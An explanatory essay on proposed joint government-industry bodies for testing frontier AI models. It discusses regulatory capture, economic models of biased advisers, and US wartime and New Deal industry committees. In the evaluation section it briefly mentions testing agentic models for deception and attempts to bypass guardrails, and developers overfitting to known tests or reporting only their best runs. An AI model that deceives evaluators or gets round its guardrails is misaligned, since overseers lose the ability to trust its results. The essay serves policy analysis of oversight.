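# Joint government and industry bodies for AI standards and evaluations, with competing firms as members

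## What is a joint body, and why do governments give competing firms seats?

Governments sometimes let competing companies help write the rules for their own products, and several developers of the most capable AI models now want a similar arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to test such models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes as a private body that polices Wall Street, funded by the industry and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI,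 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and launch by early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Through it, three companies that compete for the same customers would help set the standards and tests that their own models must pass. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 30 November that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

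### Terms

A joint body sets standards, gives advice or tests products, and both government and firms take part in it. Hassabis's proposal fits because federal agencies would oversee the body and work with it on national security tests. SAFA, as The Information described it, is not a joint body because no public authority takes part.

A dual-role member is a person who sits on a public or joint body while working for, or holding a stake in, a firm that the body's decisions affect. An example would be an engineer who votes on a test that her employer's next model must pass.

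A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the key features of the supervised kind: firms must join, the industry pays, and an agency can direct or veto the organisation's actions. The US Congress has used this model for stockbrokers, futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

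Capture occurs when a public body's decisions shift steadily away from the public's interests and towards those of the firms it deals with. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a demanding standard of proof for anyone who alleges capture. They should make a falsifiable claim about what the public interest was, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Evidence that firms profited from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because a sound rule can also benefit the firms it regulates.

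Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, firms have reduced the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and agency. They suspect that most cases are weak. If they are right, finding that firms have gained some influence over a joint body is a reason to try repairing it before considering closing it.

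The test is hard to apply because people define the public interest differently. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for a body with a statutory mandate, but it would not work for SAFA, which would have none.

### Four powers and five types

Some joint bodies only advise. Others write standards, test products or impose sanctions, and a few do all four. A body's powers limit the harm that a dual-role member can do. An agency can ignore an adviser who slants advice in favour of an employer. A member who drafts a standard influences every later test against it. A tester may see a rival's unreleased product, and whoever controls sanctions may be able to keep that product off the market.

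The AI proposals differ mainly on sanctions. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but that Anthropic's Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, while Google DeepMind's Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body* (2026), reports on SAFA mention standards for testing, incident reporting and certifying outside auditors, but no enforcement powers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the three companies were still considering whether SAFA should test models itself.

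The table shows the usual arrangement for five types of body, though individual bodies depart from it. A balance rule (second row) requires that no single interest group dominate a committee.

| Type | Who appoints | Who votes | Who pays | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | The minister or agency that wants advice | Members, on recommendations only | Usually the government, though employers often cover members' time | The minister or agency |
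| Consensus standards committee | A standards organisation, often under a balance rule | Members, who look for general agreement rather than a bare majority | Members' employers, fees and sales of the standards | The standards organisation on the text; a legislature, agency or buyer on whether it binds |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Members elect some or all industry governors; independent governors often come through a nominating committee | The board (at FINRA, 12 public and 10 industry governors, by Thomas's count) | The industry | The supervising agency, then the courts |
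| Testing consortium | The founding members, by contract | Members' representatives | Members, sometimes with public grants | The consortium on the test; each member on its own product, unless a law or contract gives the result force |
| Public regulator with industry consultation | The government or legislature | Officials; firms only comment | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | The regulator, subject to the courts |

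Firms on the board of a supervised self-regulatory organisation vote on rules that an agency can still reject, while firms that consult with a public regulator have no vote. Australia is planning a regulator for frontier AI that would enforce duties with penalties and draw on the country's AI Safety Institute for technical expertise, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's note *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has left thresholds and other details to consultation, where developers will be able to give their views.

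### What a standard and an evaluation are

A technical standard is a document that describes how to make, measure or manage something, ideally in enough detail that two people checking the same product separately would reach the same result. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish several for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, while ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. An auditor can certify a company against requirements, but only with the right resources. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the founders of a new AI safety centre in Eswatini hope to offer certification and acknowledge that it depends on validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

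Publication of a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. It can become binding in several ways:

- A legislature or agency can write it into law. In the United States, Thomas explains, the rules of a supervised self-regulatory organisation have the force of law, but courts do not let them take effect until the government approves them. The reason is a doctrine that limits the handing of public power to private groups.
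- A customer or an insurer can demand compliance in a contract, and a supplier that wants the business must then conform.
- A government can refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. Thomas proposes that the US executive branch use its purchasing in this way for AI standards before Congress passes any statute.

Contracts and procurement can require companies to follow a standard without a new vote in a legislature. The firms on a standards committee can therefore end up writing obligations for companies that never sat on it.

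An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. For a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability, the evaluator typically gets access before release and picks a danger to study, such as help with a cyberattack. The evaluator then writes tasks that stand in for the danger, such as finding a flaw in software built for the test. The model attempts each task many times, because its answers vary, and the evaluator scores the results. The evaluator also tests whether the safeguards hold against a user determined to get around them. For models that act on their own over many steps, Hassabis would add tests for signs of deception and for attempts to bypass guardrails.

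Somebody must then decide what score is too dangerous, and measurement cannot settle this because it depends on how much risk the public should bear. Choosing the tasks and deciding who can see the questions also require judgement. A developer that knows the questions in advance can tune a model to them, which is called overfitting, so Hassabis wants the standards body to write "held-out" tests that developers never see. Under his proposal, the body would at first write its tests in consultation with developers and would build the capacity to work alone later. Dual-role members would have the most influence in that early period, when the body would be least able to check them.

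### Why governments seat firms

The most obvious reason to give firms seats is their knowledge. The people who train a frontier model know how they built it and where it tends to fail, and outsiders can learn much of this only from them. In the US government, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Industry insiders worry that it has too little expertise and funding for increasingly complex models, ETV Bharat reports. They may be right, although people in the industry also stand to gain influence if others believe them. The same gap in knowledge makes abuse harder to detect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists it, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely. So the case for giving firms seats is strongest in the fields where the public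 has the most trouble checking how firms use them.

Speed is another reason governments give firms seats. Thomas argues that an industry can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency, and Hassabis wants evaluations updated perhaps every quarter to start with. But Thomas concedes that a self-regulatory organisation under no pressure would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He therefore proposes a supervisor that can set a deadline and impose its own rule if the organisation does not respond adequately. On this account, firms work quickly because they prefer to write the rule themselves, so giving them seats without the threat of an imposed rule may do little to speed up the work.

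Frontier testing needs large amounts of computing power and engineers who, by Thomas's estimate, cost roughly $1 million a year each. Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from industry. The need for funding is a good argument for a levy but a weak one for giving firms seats, because a government can take an industry's money without giving it a vote. Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to all their customers, partly so that no single developer gains leverage by paying for the testing.

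Firms' willingness to comply matters most where no law compels them. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would begin by voluntarily handing over models up to 30 days before release, and a company is more likely to do so for a body it helped design. But a seat does not win over a firm that objects to the whole idea. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat. Gaining firms' compliance is an even weaker reason to give them seats where the law compels them. Australia's planned law would require developers to allow independent evaluation whether or not they helped make the rules.

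Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, with higher pay, a levy on industry, faster procedures and experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never done so, yet has repeatedly combined these features in self-regulatory organisations. This argument is based on the habits of one legislature, so it has less force in other countries. A regulator without industry members would also still face pressure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* expects AI to threaten the interests of teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, and these groups could pressure a regulator too.

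### Three dangers

One danger is that the members make the rules too lax for everyone. An often-cited example is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss reprint the letter but warn that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter, and is not direct evidence that the commission went on to favour the railroads.

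The members may also write rules that exclude outsiders. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the US workplace standard for cotton dust once they had met it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking. In AI, the worry is about certification. The Next Web observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections to get through a burdensome process, while startups and open-source developers do not.

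The last danger is that a rule may favour one member over another. Hassabis's list of good practice includes models that produce human-readable text so that evaluators can follow their reasoning. A developer whose models already do this could meet such a requirement without changing them, while a rival whose models reason in a form that people cannot read might have to rebuild them. The requirement could still be a good one. Favouritism is hard to prove because the member who gains from a rule may also have an honest safety argument for it.

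These dangers need different remedies. Rival members do little to prevent lax rules when all of them gain from an easy test, so the votes have to come from people with no stake in the industry, or a supervisor must have the power to tighten the rules. To prevent exclusion, someone other than the members should decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor because established firms would choose the coverage that suits them. Favouritism is the only one of these dangers that the other members have their own reasons to oppose. Recusal, in which members withdraw from decisions where they have an interest, can also help, as can Thomas's proposal that developers elect the industry governors jointly instead of holding one seat each.

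A remedy for one danger can fail to address another or make it worse. Recusal cannot prevent lax rules, because every industry member would have to step aside. Extra seats for small developers make exclusion less likely but may add votes for an easy test. Abolition removes a barrier to newcomers, but if the industry wanted weak rules all along, abolition gives it what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss make a related distinction between anticompetitive capture and what they call "corrosive" capture, for which they name wholesale replacement of the regulatory regime as an option.

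## When does rivalry between members keep them honest?

Competing firms in a joint body may police one another, since each has reason to object when a rule favours a rival. Whether they do depends on what they disagree about and how much of what they say an outsider can check.

### Which interests get the rules they want

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He rejected the common view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new firms, curbs on substitute products or fixed prices. Stigler thought industries would usually prefer barriers to cash, because new firms would claim a share of any subsidy. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since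 the board's creation in 1938.

In his account, legislators go along because a favour to an industry costs each voter too little to be worth investigating, while the industry gains enough to reward the legislators who help it with votes and money. ProMarket (2021) traces part of this argument to Mancur Olson, who held that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected lower limits in states where the average rail haul was short. He expected higher limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. The data fitted all three expectations. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks,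 and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust".

Stigler's truck figures are thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and a critic in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Readers now treat the article as a founding text on capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. His evidence would not pass Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires proof of intent and of harm to the public interest. The truck figures show only that the limits matched the economic interests at stake, which was all Stigler was looking for at that point. A rule in Texas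 and Louisiana comes closer to meeting the test. It let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of freight if it served one railroad station, but only half as much if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that difference.

The railroads had less success in states with many trucks on farms, which allowed heavier trucks. Veterinarians, whose customers were livestock farmers, got licensing later in the states with the most livestock relative to rural population. In both cases an organised group stood to lose from the rule and could fight it. A rival firm on a committee might likewise fight a rule that would hurt it. *Law Proofing the Future* applies Stigler's theory to AI and concludes that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. That conclusion is most convincing where the companies want the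 same thing.

### How much one biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning that the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the decision-maker cannot check it.

Suppose an agency must set a danger threshold between 0 and 1, above which a developer may not release an AI model. The best threshold depends on facts that the developer knows but the agency doesn't, and the agency considers every value equally likely. The agency's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold it sets and the best one. The developer wants a threshold 0.1 higher than the best one, and the agency knows this.

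An exact report from the developer is not credible. If the agency believed whatever number the developer named, the developer would add 0.1 to the true number. If the agency then subtracted 0.1, the developer would add 0.2, and so on without end.

A vaguer report can be credible. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", where "low" means that the best threshold lies below some dividing point, *a*. The agency then chooses the middle of the range it has heard, which is *a*/2 after "low" and (*a* + 1)/2 after "high". For the developer to report honestly, it must have no preference between the two words when the best threshold is exactly *a*. At that point it wants *a* + 0.1, so *a* + 0.1 must lie halfway between the agency's two choices:

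*a* + 0.1 = (2*a* + 1)/4, which gives *a* = 0.3.

The agency sets the threshold at 0.15 if the developer says "low" and at 0.65 if it says "high". If the best threshold is 0.3, the developer would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If the best threshold is below 0.3, the developer prefers the result of saying "low", and if it is above 0.3, the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie.

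Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate Crawford and Sobel's general formula: with *N* possible messages and a bias of *b*, the *n*th dividing point lies at *n*/*N* − 2*n*(*N* − *n*)*b*. A finer report with three messages is impossible at a bias of 0.1, because the first dividing point would fall below zero. With two messages, the single dividing point is 1/2 − 2*b*, which reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or above, the developer can convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof.

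With no advice, the agency would choose 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the error falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, so even a biased adviser can remove almost two-thirds of it. This is the best case, because the agency may instead ignore the developer, who then has no reason to say anything useful. The agency learns most when the developer argues for strictness, because "low" narrows the answer to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7.

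The same arithmetic weakens the case for letting firms advise but never decide. If the agency let the developer choose, the decision would miss by 0.1 every time, for a squared error of 0.01. That is a third of the agency's loss when it listens to the developer and then decides for itself. Letting the developer decide is better than ignoring it as long as the bias is below about 0.29. Above that, the agency would do better to guess, but it cannot know which case applies unless it can measure the bias.

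### What a second adviser adds

In Krishna and Morgan's model, two advisers who both know the truth speak in turn to a decision-maker, in front of each other. The outcome depends on the direction of the advisers' biases.

Krishna and Morgan prove that adding a more biased adviser on the same side never helps the decision-maker. In one of their examples, both advisers want a higher number than the decision-maker does, one by 1/40 and the other by 1/9. Consulting only the less biased adviser leaves an expected error of 0.0083. If neither adviser knew about the other, combining their reports would cut this slightly, to 0.0081. When they do know, the lowest error the decision-maker can achieve while giving weight to both is 0.0247, about three times the error from consulting the less biased adviser alone. An adviser can exaggerate more safely when the next speaker will go along with it, so the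 decision-maker has to treat both with more caution.

Advisers biased in opposite directions can do far better. The developer in the earlier example wants a threshold 0.1 above the best one. Suppose a safety group that wants a threshold below the best one also advises the agency, and recommends a number first. The agency accepts the group's number unless the developer then recommends one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it accepts the developer's.

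Suppose the best threshold is 0.5 and the developer would like 0.6. If the group reports 0.5, the developer can object only by naming 0.7 or more. That is no closer to 0.6 than 0.5 is, so it agrees. If the group reports 0.45 instead, the developer can object and get 0.65, which it prefers. The group then ends up with a laxer threshold than if it had told the truth. The threat of an objection keeps the group honest as long as the best threshold is below 0.8. Above that, there is no room for a credible objection 0.2 higher, so the agency learns only that the best threshold is in the top fifth of the range, and chooses 0.9.

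| Arrangement, with a developer biased by 0.1 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 |
| The developer advises alone | 0.031 |
| A second adviser joins, with an equal or larger bias on the same side | 0.031 at best |
| The developer decides alone | 0.010 |
| A safety group with the opposite bias speaks first | 0.0007 |

In this arrangement, it doesn't matter how far the safety group's preferences are from the public's, but the developer must be fairly moderate. If the group is an extremist, which Krishna and Morgan define as an adviser who would prefer the highest (or lowest) threshold whatever the facts, the developer must also speak last. Two extremists convey no information, whether they are consulted together or separately. The published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), adds that opposed advisers may reveal the whole truth if they can rebut each other in a longer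 debate.

So far the advisers have been free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another group of models, in which they can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) used this assumption in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* to examine the belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of their conditions, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

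Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between the parties, because such a person knows which test results ought to exist and assumes that a missing one is bad. Competition is not generally enough to protect a naive or ill-informed decision-maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for expertise. A public agency with a small technical staff therefore has the most to gain from members whose interests are opposed.

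### Where AI developers disagree

When a company's model is tested, the company wants it to pass and a close competitor would be glad to see it fail, more or less regardless of the facts. That makes them extremists in Krishna and Morgan's sense, and an agency would learn little from their bare assertions. But the dispute meets Milgrom and Roberts's condition, because the competitor wants it known if the model is dangerous and the company wants it known if the model is safe. Rivalry can therefore help, as long as someone can produce evidence, such as complete test logs or an attack that a third party can repeat.

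The competitor will seldom have that evidence for an unreleased model, because it has not used the model. Giving it access would let it study a rival's product before launch. An independent tester could gather the evidence instead, but the competitor could then only suggest what to look for and challenge results that seem too good.

Developers have much more in common when the body decides how strict everyone's thresholds should be, because they all lose sales while a model waits for clearance. This makes them like-minded advisers in Krishna and Morgan's sense, so adding an informed member who wants stricter rules than the public needs would do more good than adding another developer.

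The exception is a developer that is ahead on safety. If its model would pass a strict test and its competitors' models would not, it has a commercial reason to argue for strictness. It may then provide the opposition to lenient tests that the panel otherwise lacks, though its interest could change with its next model.

### Why members might want an expensive test

Members may also agree that testing should cost a lot. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman pointed out that a firm can drive competitors out of a market by raising their costs as well as by undercutting their prices. They argued in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) that the threat to raise costs is credible, and that the strategy can be profitable even if the rival stays in business, whereas a firm that sells at a loss has to wait for its rival to leave before it can recover the money.

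Tests that cost every developer the same amount can favour large firms. If they cost each developer $20 million a year, for example, they take up 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion and 20% at one with $100 million. If the tests keep small competitors out, and the large company can then raise its prices by more than 0.1% without losing customers, it gains more from the tests than it spends on them.

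Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the older theory dealt mainly with costs that rise with output. One early example was a negotiated wage increase. A release test is closer to a fixed cost, which is the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a million. It does not raise the cost of each extra sale, so a small developer that stays in the market has no immediate reason to raise its prices. The large company gains mainly when small developers leave the market or never enter it. If those developers were no threat to its prices, it pays for the test and gains nothing.

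A test that burdens small firms may still be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. His examples include the US requirement that drug makers prove their products are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily, and the 2010 bank reforms, after which many smaller banks left the market.

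Politics sometimes favours small firms, too. Stigler found that when the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, compared with 3.8% for the largest. A legislature could exempt small AI developers from testing or charge for tests in proportion to revenue. An exemption would leave their models untested, so charging by revenue seems better where a small company's model could be dangerous.

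Large developers may thus want cheaper tests than the public needs, because testing delays their own products, or more expensive ones, because the cost deters newcomers. An agency therefore cannot assume that a strict proposal serves the public. Rivalry among the large members offers little protection against excessive costs, since the firms that would suffer most are not members. Courts have heard similar complaints about product standards in other industries.

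### Where the assumptions break down

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the advisers know the exact truth. No AI developer knows the best threshold for a dangerous capability, and each knows its own models far better than it knows anyone else's. Krishna and Morgan accept that real experts hold different pieces of information and that pooling them is valuable in itself. It would therefore be too pessimistic to conclude from their result on like-minded advisers that a second developer is useless. Their result on opposed advisers applies even less well to AI. A safety group can discipline a developer only if it also knows roughly what the truth is, and governments give developers seats because few outsiders do.

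In theory, an agency can get the whole truth from two developers who share a bias by having each submit a number privately and acting on the lower one. Neither gains by exaggerating, because the agency would act on the other's honest number. But Krishna and Morgan warn that this result collapses if advisers observe the truth with even a slight error. It would also fail if the two developers discussed their numbers beforehand.

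The agency in these models also knows how biased each adviser is. In practice, it has to guess from their public positions and financial interests. Researchers have looked for such bias in the votes of drug advisory committees, but AI bodies are too new to have much of a record. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studied two partly informed experts who may be moderately or extremely biased, and only the experts know which. If the decision-maker worries enough about extreme advice, consulting one expert can be better than consulting two.

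Evidence can be easier to falsify than Milgrom and Roberts assumed. Vaccari (2023) observes that parties can often misreport at a reasonable cost. A developer could run a test fifty times and submit only the ten best runs, all with genuine logs. To learn about the other forty, the agency would need its own testers or a rule requiring developers to register each run in advance.

The most serious omission from both models is probably side deals, since their advisers compete over only a single decision. Members of a standing committee meet repeatedly, and two developers could tacitly agree to go easy on each other's AI models. If one broke the agreement, the other could retaliate at the next review, which makes the agreement easier to sustain. Repeated dealings can also encourage honesty, because an adviser who expects to be consulted again has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy.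 That reason is strong only if the agency eventually finds out who was right. For example, nobody's reputation suffers when a model passes a lax test and causes no visible harm for a year.

Such bargains are easier to strike and monitor when the body has few members. Adding developers would make them harder to sustain, but would do little to change what developers as a group want from the rules.

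All these results also depend on a decision-maker who is independent of the advisers and free to ignore them. If the members vote on the standard themselves, they are bargaining over it, and a member who knows of a flaw in a rival's model can trade its silence for a concession. Under Hassabis's plan, a dissenting developer could take its evidence to the supervising agencies, whereas SAFA, as reported, would have no official to hear the complaint.

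## What happened when wartime governments relied on industry committees?

Between 1916 and 1945, the United States government repeatedly asked competing companies to help run their own industries. During the two world wars, it was also the main customer for much of what they made. The evidence of harm is clearest for the Depression, when the government let firms write rules for markets where the public did most of the buying.

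### Sellers advise the buyer, 1916 to 1918

Congress prepared for the First World War by setting up a Council of National Defense, made up of cabinet secretaries, and an Advisory Commission of outsiders. U.S. Code's *Federal Government Agencies* traces the commission to an act of 29 August 1916, seven months before the country entered the war. Businessmen such as the financier Bernard Baruch did much of the commission's work. The government paid many of them a token dollar a year because the law generally prevented it from accepting unpaid work, and most of these "dollar-a-year men" still drew salaries from their companies. About 1,000 people served on these terms during the war.

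Committees of industrialists advised the government on purchases from their own trades. They knew who could make what, and how soon, which the government urgently needed to know. Professional bodies also helped, and in April 1917 the American Institute of Accountants appointed a committee that examined contracts and found accountants for the building of army camps. Manufacturers had a conflict of interest, however, when their committees recommended prices, because those prices affected their own income.

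Congress addressed this conflict in 1917 in *An Act To provide further for the national security and defense*, a food and fuel law usually called the Lever Act. Section 3 covered anyone who acted for the United States, paid or unpaid, "including an advisory capacity". For example, a copper executive on a committee that advised on copper could not press a purchasing officer to buy from his own company. He could recommend such a purchase to a government board, or let his committee do so, only after disclosing his interest in writing, and he could not take part in awarding the contract. If he wilfully broke these rules, he faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

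These penalties were severe, but the clause had gaps. Disclosure tells an official about an adviser's bias, which the agency in Crawford and Sobel's model needs to know. It does not bring in anyone with the opposite interest, and on a committee of copper producers every member would disclose much the same thing. The clause also covered only contracts and orders, so an executive who persuaded the army to adopt a specification that suited his factory, before any contract was being considered, might have stayed within the law. A similar clause would do little for a body that tests AI models, because its members would be influencing a test rather than a sale.

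The clause shows that Congress feared self-dealing. It is not evidence that committee members had enriched themselves.

The government then tried to separate industry's representatives from its own. The trades ran "war service committees" to represent the sellers, while the War Industries Board, which the Council of National Defense had founded in July 1917, set up commodity sections to deal with each trade for the government. This changed very little for some advisers. The accountants' committee, for example, moved from the Council to the accountants' institute, where the same people continued the same work, but officials could now treat its advice as coming from an outside interest.

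The separation was also incomplete on the government's side. According to the court opinion in *United States v. McFarland*, some or all members of the board's Wool Division were experts from the wool industry. Hewitt and Lawson write in a history textbook that Baruch, who took charge of the board in March 1918, recruited staff from the businesses it regulated. A wool merchant could therefore be negotiating with a former competitor, or with someone who expected to return to the trade after the war. The board was less exposed to this conflict of interest when setting prices, because its price-fixing committee included an army officer, a navy officer and the economist Frank Taussig, none of whom depended on a supplier for his career.

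Hewitt and Lawson judge the board largely ineffective before Baruch arrived. Industrial production rose 20% under the board by one estimate, but most of the war material came too late to be of use. The fighting ended in November 1918 and the board dissolved on 1 January 1919, so its stronger version was tested by only about eight months of war.

The government's position as a buyer probably did more to restrain the sellers than the conflict-of-interest clause did. Under the Lever Act, the President could requisition supplies for the army and navy and take over factories and mines that produced food, fuel and similar necessities. An owner who disputed the compensation received 75% of it and had to sue for the rest. According to Hewitt and Lawson, Baruch won cooperation mainly with lucrative contracts and seldom used coercion. But a supplier who knew the government could seize its plant had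 a good reason to accept a contract. Most governments today buy only a small part of what AI developers sell, so they have less business to offer or withhold to secure a developer's cooperation.

### Firms write the rules, 1933 to 1935

The war left many people with the impression that industries worked better when firms coordinated. Kirat and Marty argue in *From the First World War to the National Recovery Administration (1917-1935)* that the war strengthened the case for "managed competition", in which firms exchange information to avoid waste and soften slumps. During the Depression, Congress tried the idea in peacetime through the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which set up a system of industry codes under a new agency, the National Recovery Administration. Hugh Johnson, who led the agency, had served on the War Industries Board.

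The agency sent businesses pamphlets on how to draft a code of fair competition for their industry. Once the President approved a code, it had the force of law. Every code had to bind employers to maximum hours and minimum rates of pay. Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024) describes price coordination as the central aim of the act, which its supporters justified as a way to stop firms from ruining one another by selling below cost. But price coordination can just as easily stop firms from competing, and economists have since looked for signs of this in census records.

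Cement makes it unusually easy to test whether firms are competing or fixing prices, because it is heavy and expensive to ship, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. In an invented example, one plant can supply a town for $1.00 a barrel and its nearest neighbour can supply it for $1.50. If the two compete, the first plant can charge just under $1.50. If the neighbour's cost then rises to $1.60, the first plant can charge ten cents more, although its own costs have not changed. If the plants have instead agreed to charge $2.00, a change in the neighbour's cost does not affect the price.

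Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, looked for this pattern using plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935 and narrative evidence about the industry. Before the act, a plant charged more when its nearest neighbour had higher costs, which suggests the two competed. After the act, this relationship disappeared.

This is strong evidence of collusion, but there is some doubt about how much of it the code itself caused. The codes began during 1933 and ended in May 1935, so a census of 1935 covers seven months with no code in force. The result may partly reflect firms continuing to collude out of habit after the codes ended. That would be more worrying, because it would mean that a government can teach firms to collude and then be unable to make them stop.

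ICPSR's *United States Census of Manufactures, 1929-1935* describes a collection of original returns from the same census for 25 industries, which together accounted for about 20% of manufacturing output. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2014) uses such returns to study macaroni makers. After the act, prices responded less to changes in cost and varied less between plants, both signs of collusion. Yet the gap between price and cost did not change. Either the macaroni makers gained little from coordinating, or they avoided a fall in margins that competition would have brought. Cement and macaroni were only two of the several hundred industries that had codes, so they show what the system made possible but don't establish how an average code worked.

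*An Anatomy of a Cartel* uses a game-theoretic model to explain why many firms stopped complying with their codes in 1934. Firms that complied could display a patriotic emblem, the Blue Eagle, and expected consumers to boycott anyone who lost it. At first, firms overestimated the chance that the agency would punish a violation. As they learned that it seldom did, more of them broke the rules, even though the enforcement policy had hardly changed.

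Private agreements between rivals tend to fail because each member gains by cheating on the others. The Blue Eagle made cheating look riskier by adding a public penalty. A safety mark for AI models could work similarly. It would help customers avoid dangerous products, but the companies that controlled it could also withhold it from a competitor that broke some unrelated understanding among them.

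The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935 in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, partly because Congress had delegated its power to make law with too little guidance. Unless Congress had renewed them, the act's industry provisions would have expired the following month anyway. The end date limited how long the law would support the collusion in cement, but did not prevent it.

It is unclear whether this counts as capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Congress wanted firms to cooperate, so an industry that coordinated its prices was doing part of what Congress intended. But the statute's aims also included making the fullest possible use of productive capacity and avoiding undue restriction of production, and a cartel usually works against both. The cement study shows that buyers lost the benefit of competition. Calling this capture would also require evidence that the industry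 turned the agency away from the purposes Congress had set, which the census returns cannot provide.

The buyers' position explains much of the difference between 1918 and 1934. When a wartime committee inflated a price, the War Department paid it, and the department could inspect the books, refuse the contract or threaten to take the plant. The extra cost of a bag of cement in 1934 fell on thousands of builders and householders. None of them had enough at stake to investigate, a weakness that Stigler later placed at the centre of his theory.

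### A dollar a year, again

The government revived the Advisory Commission in 1940 as it began to rearm. TIME's *PROCUREMENT* counted between 400 and 500 dollar-a-year men and salaried employees at the commission's offices. Early in 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt placed war production under a new Office of Production Management, led jointly by William Knudsen, a business executive, and Sidney Hillman, a union leader.

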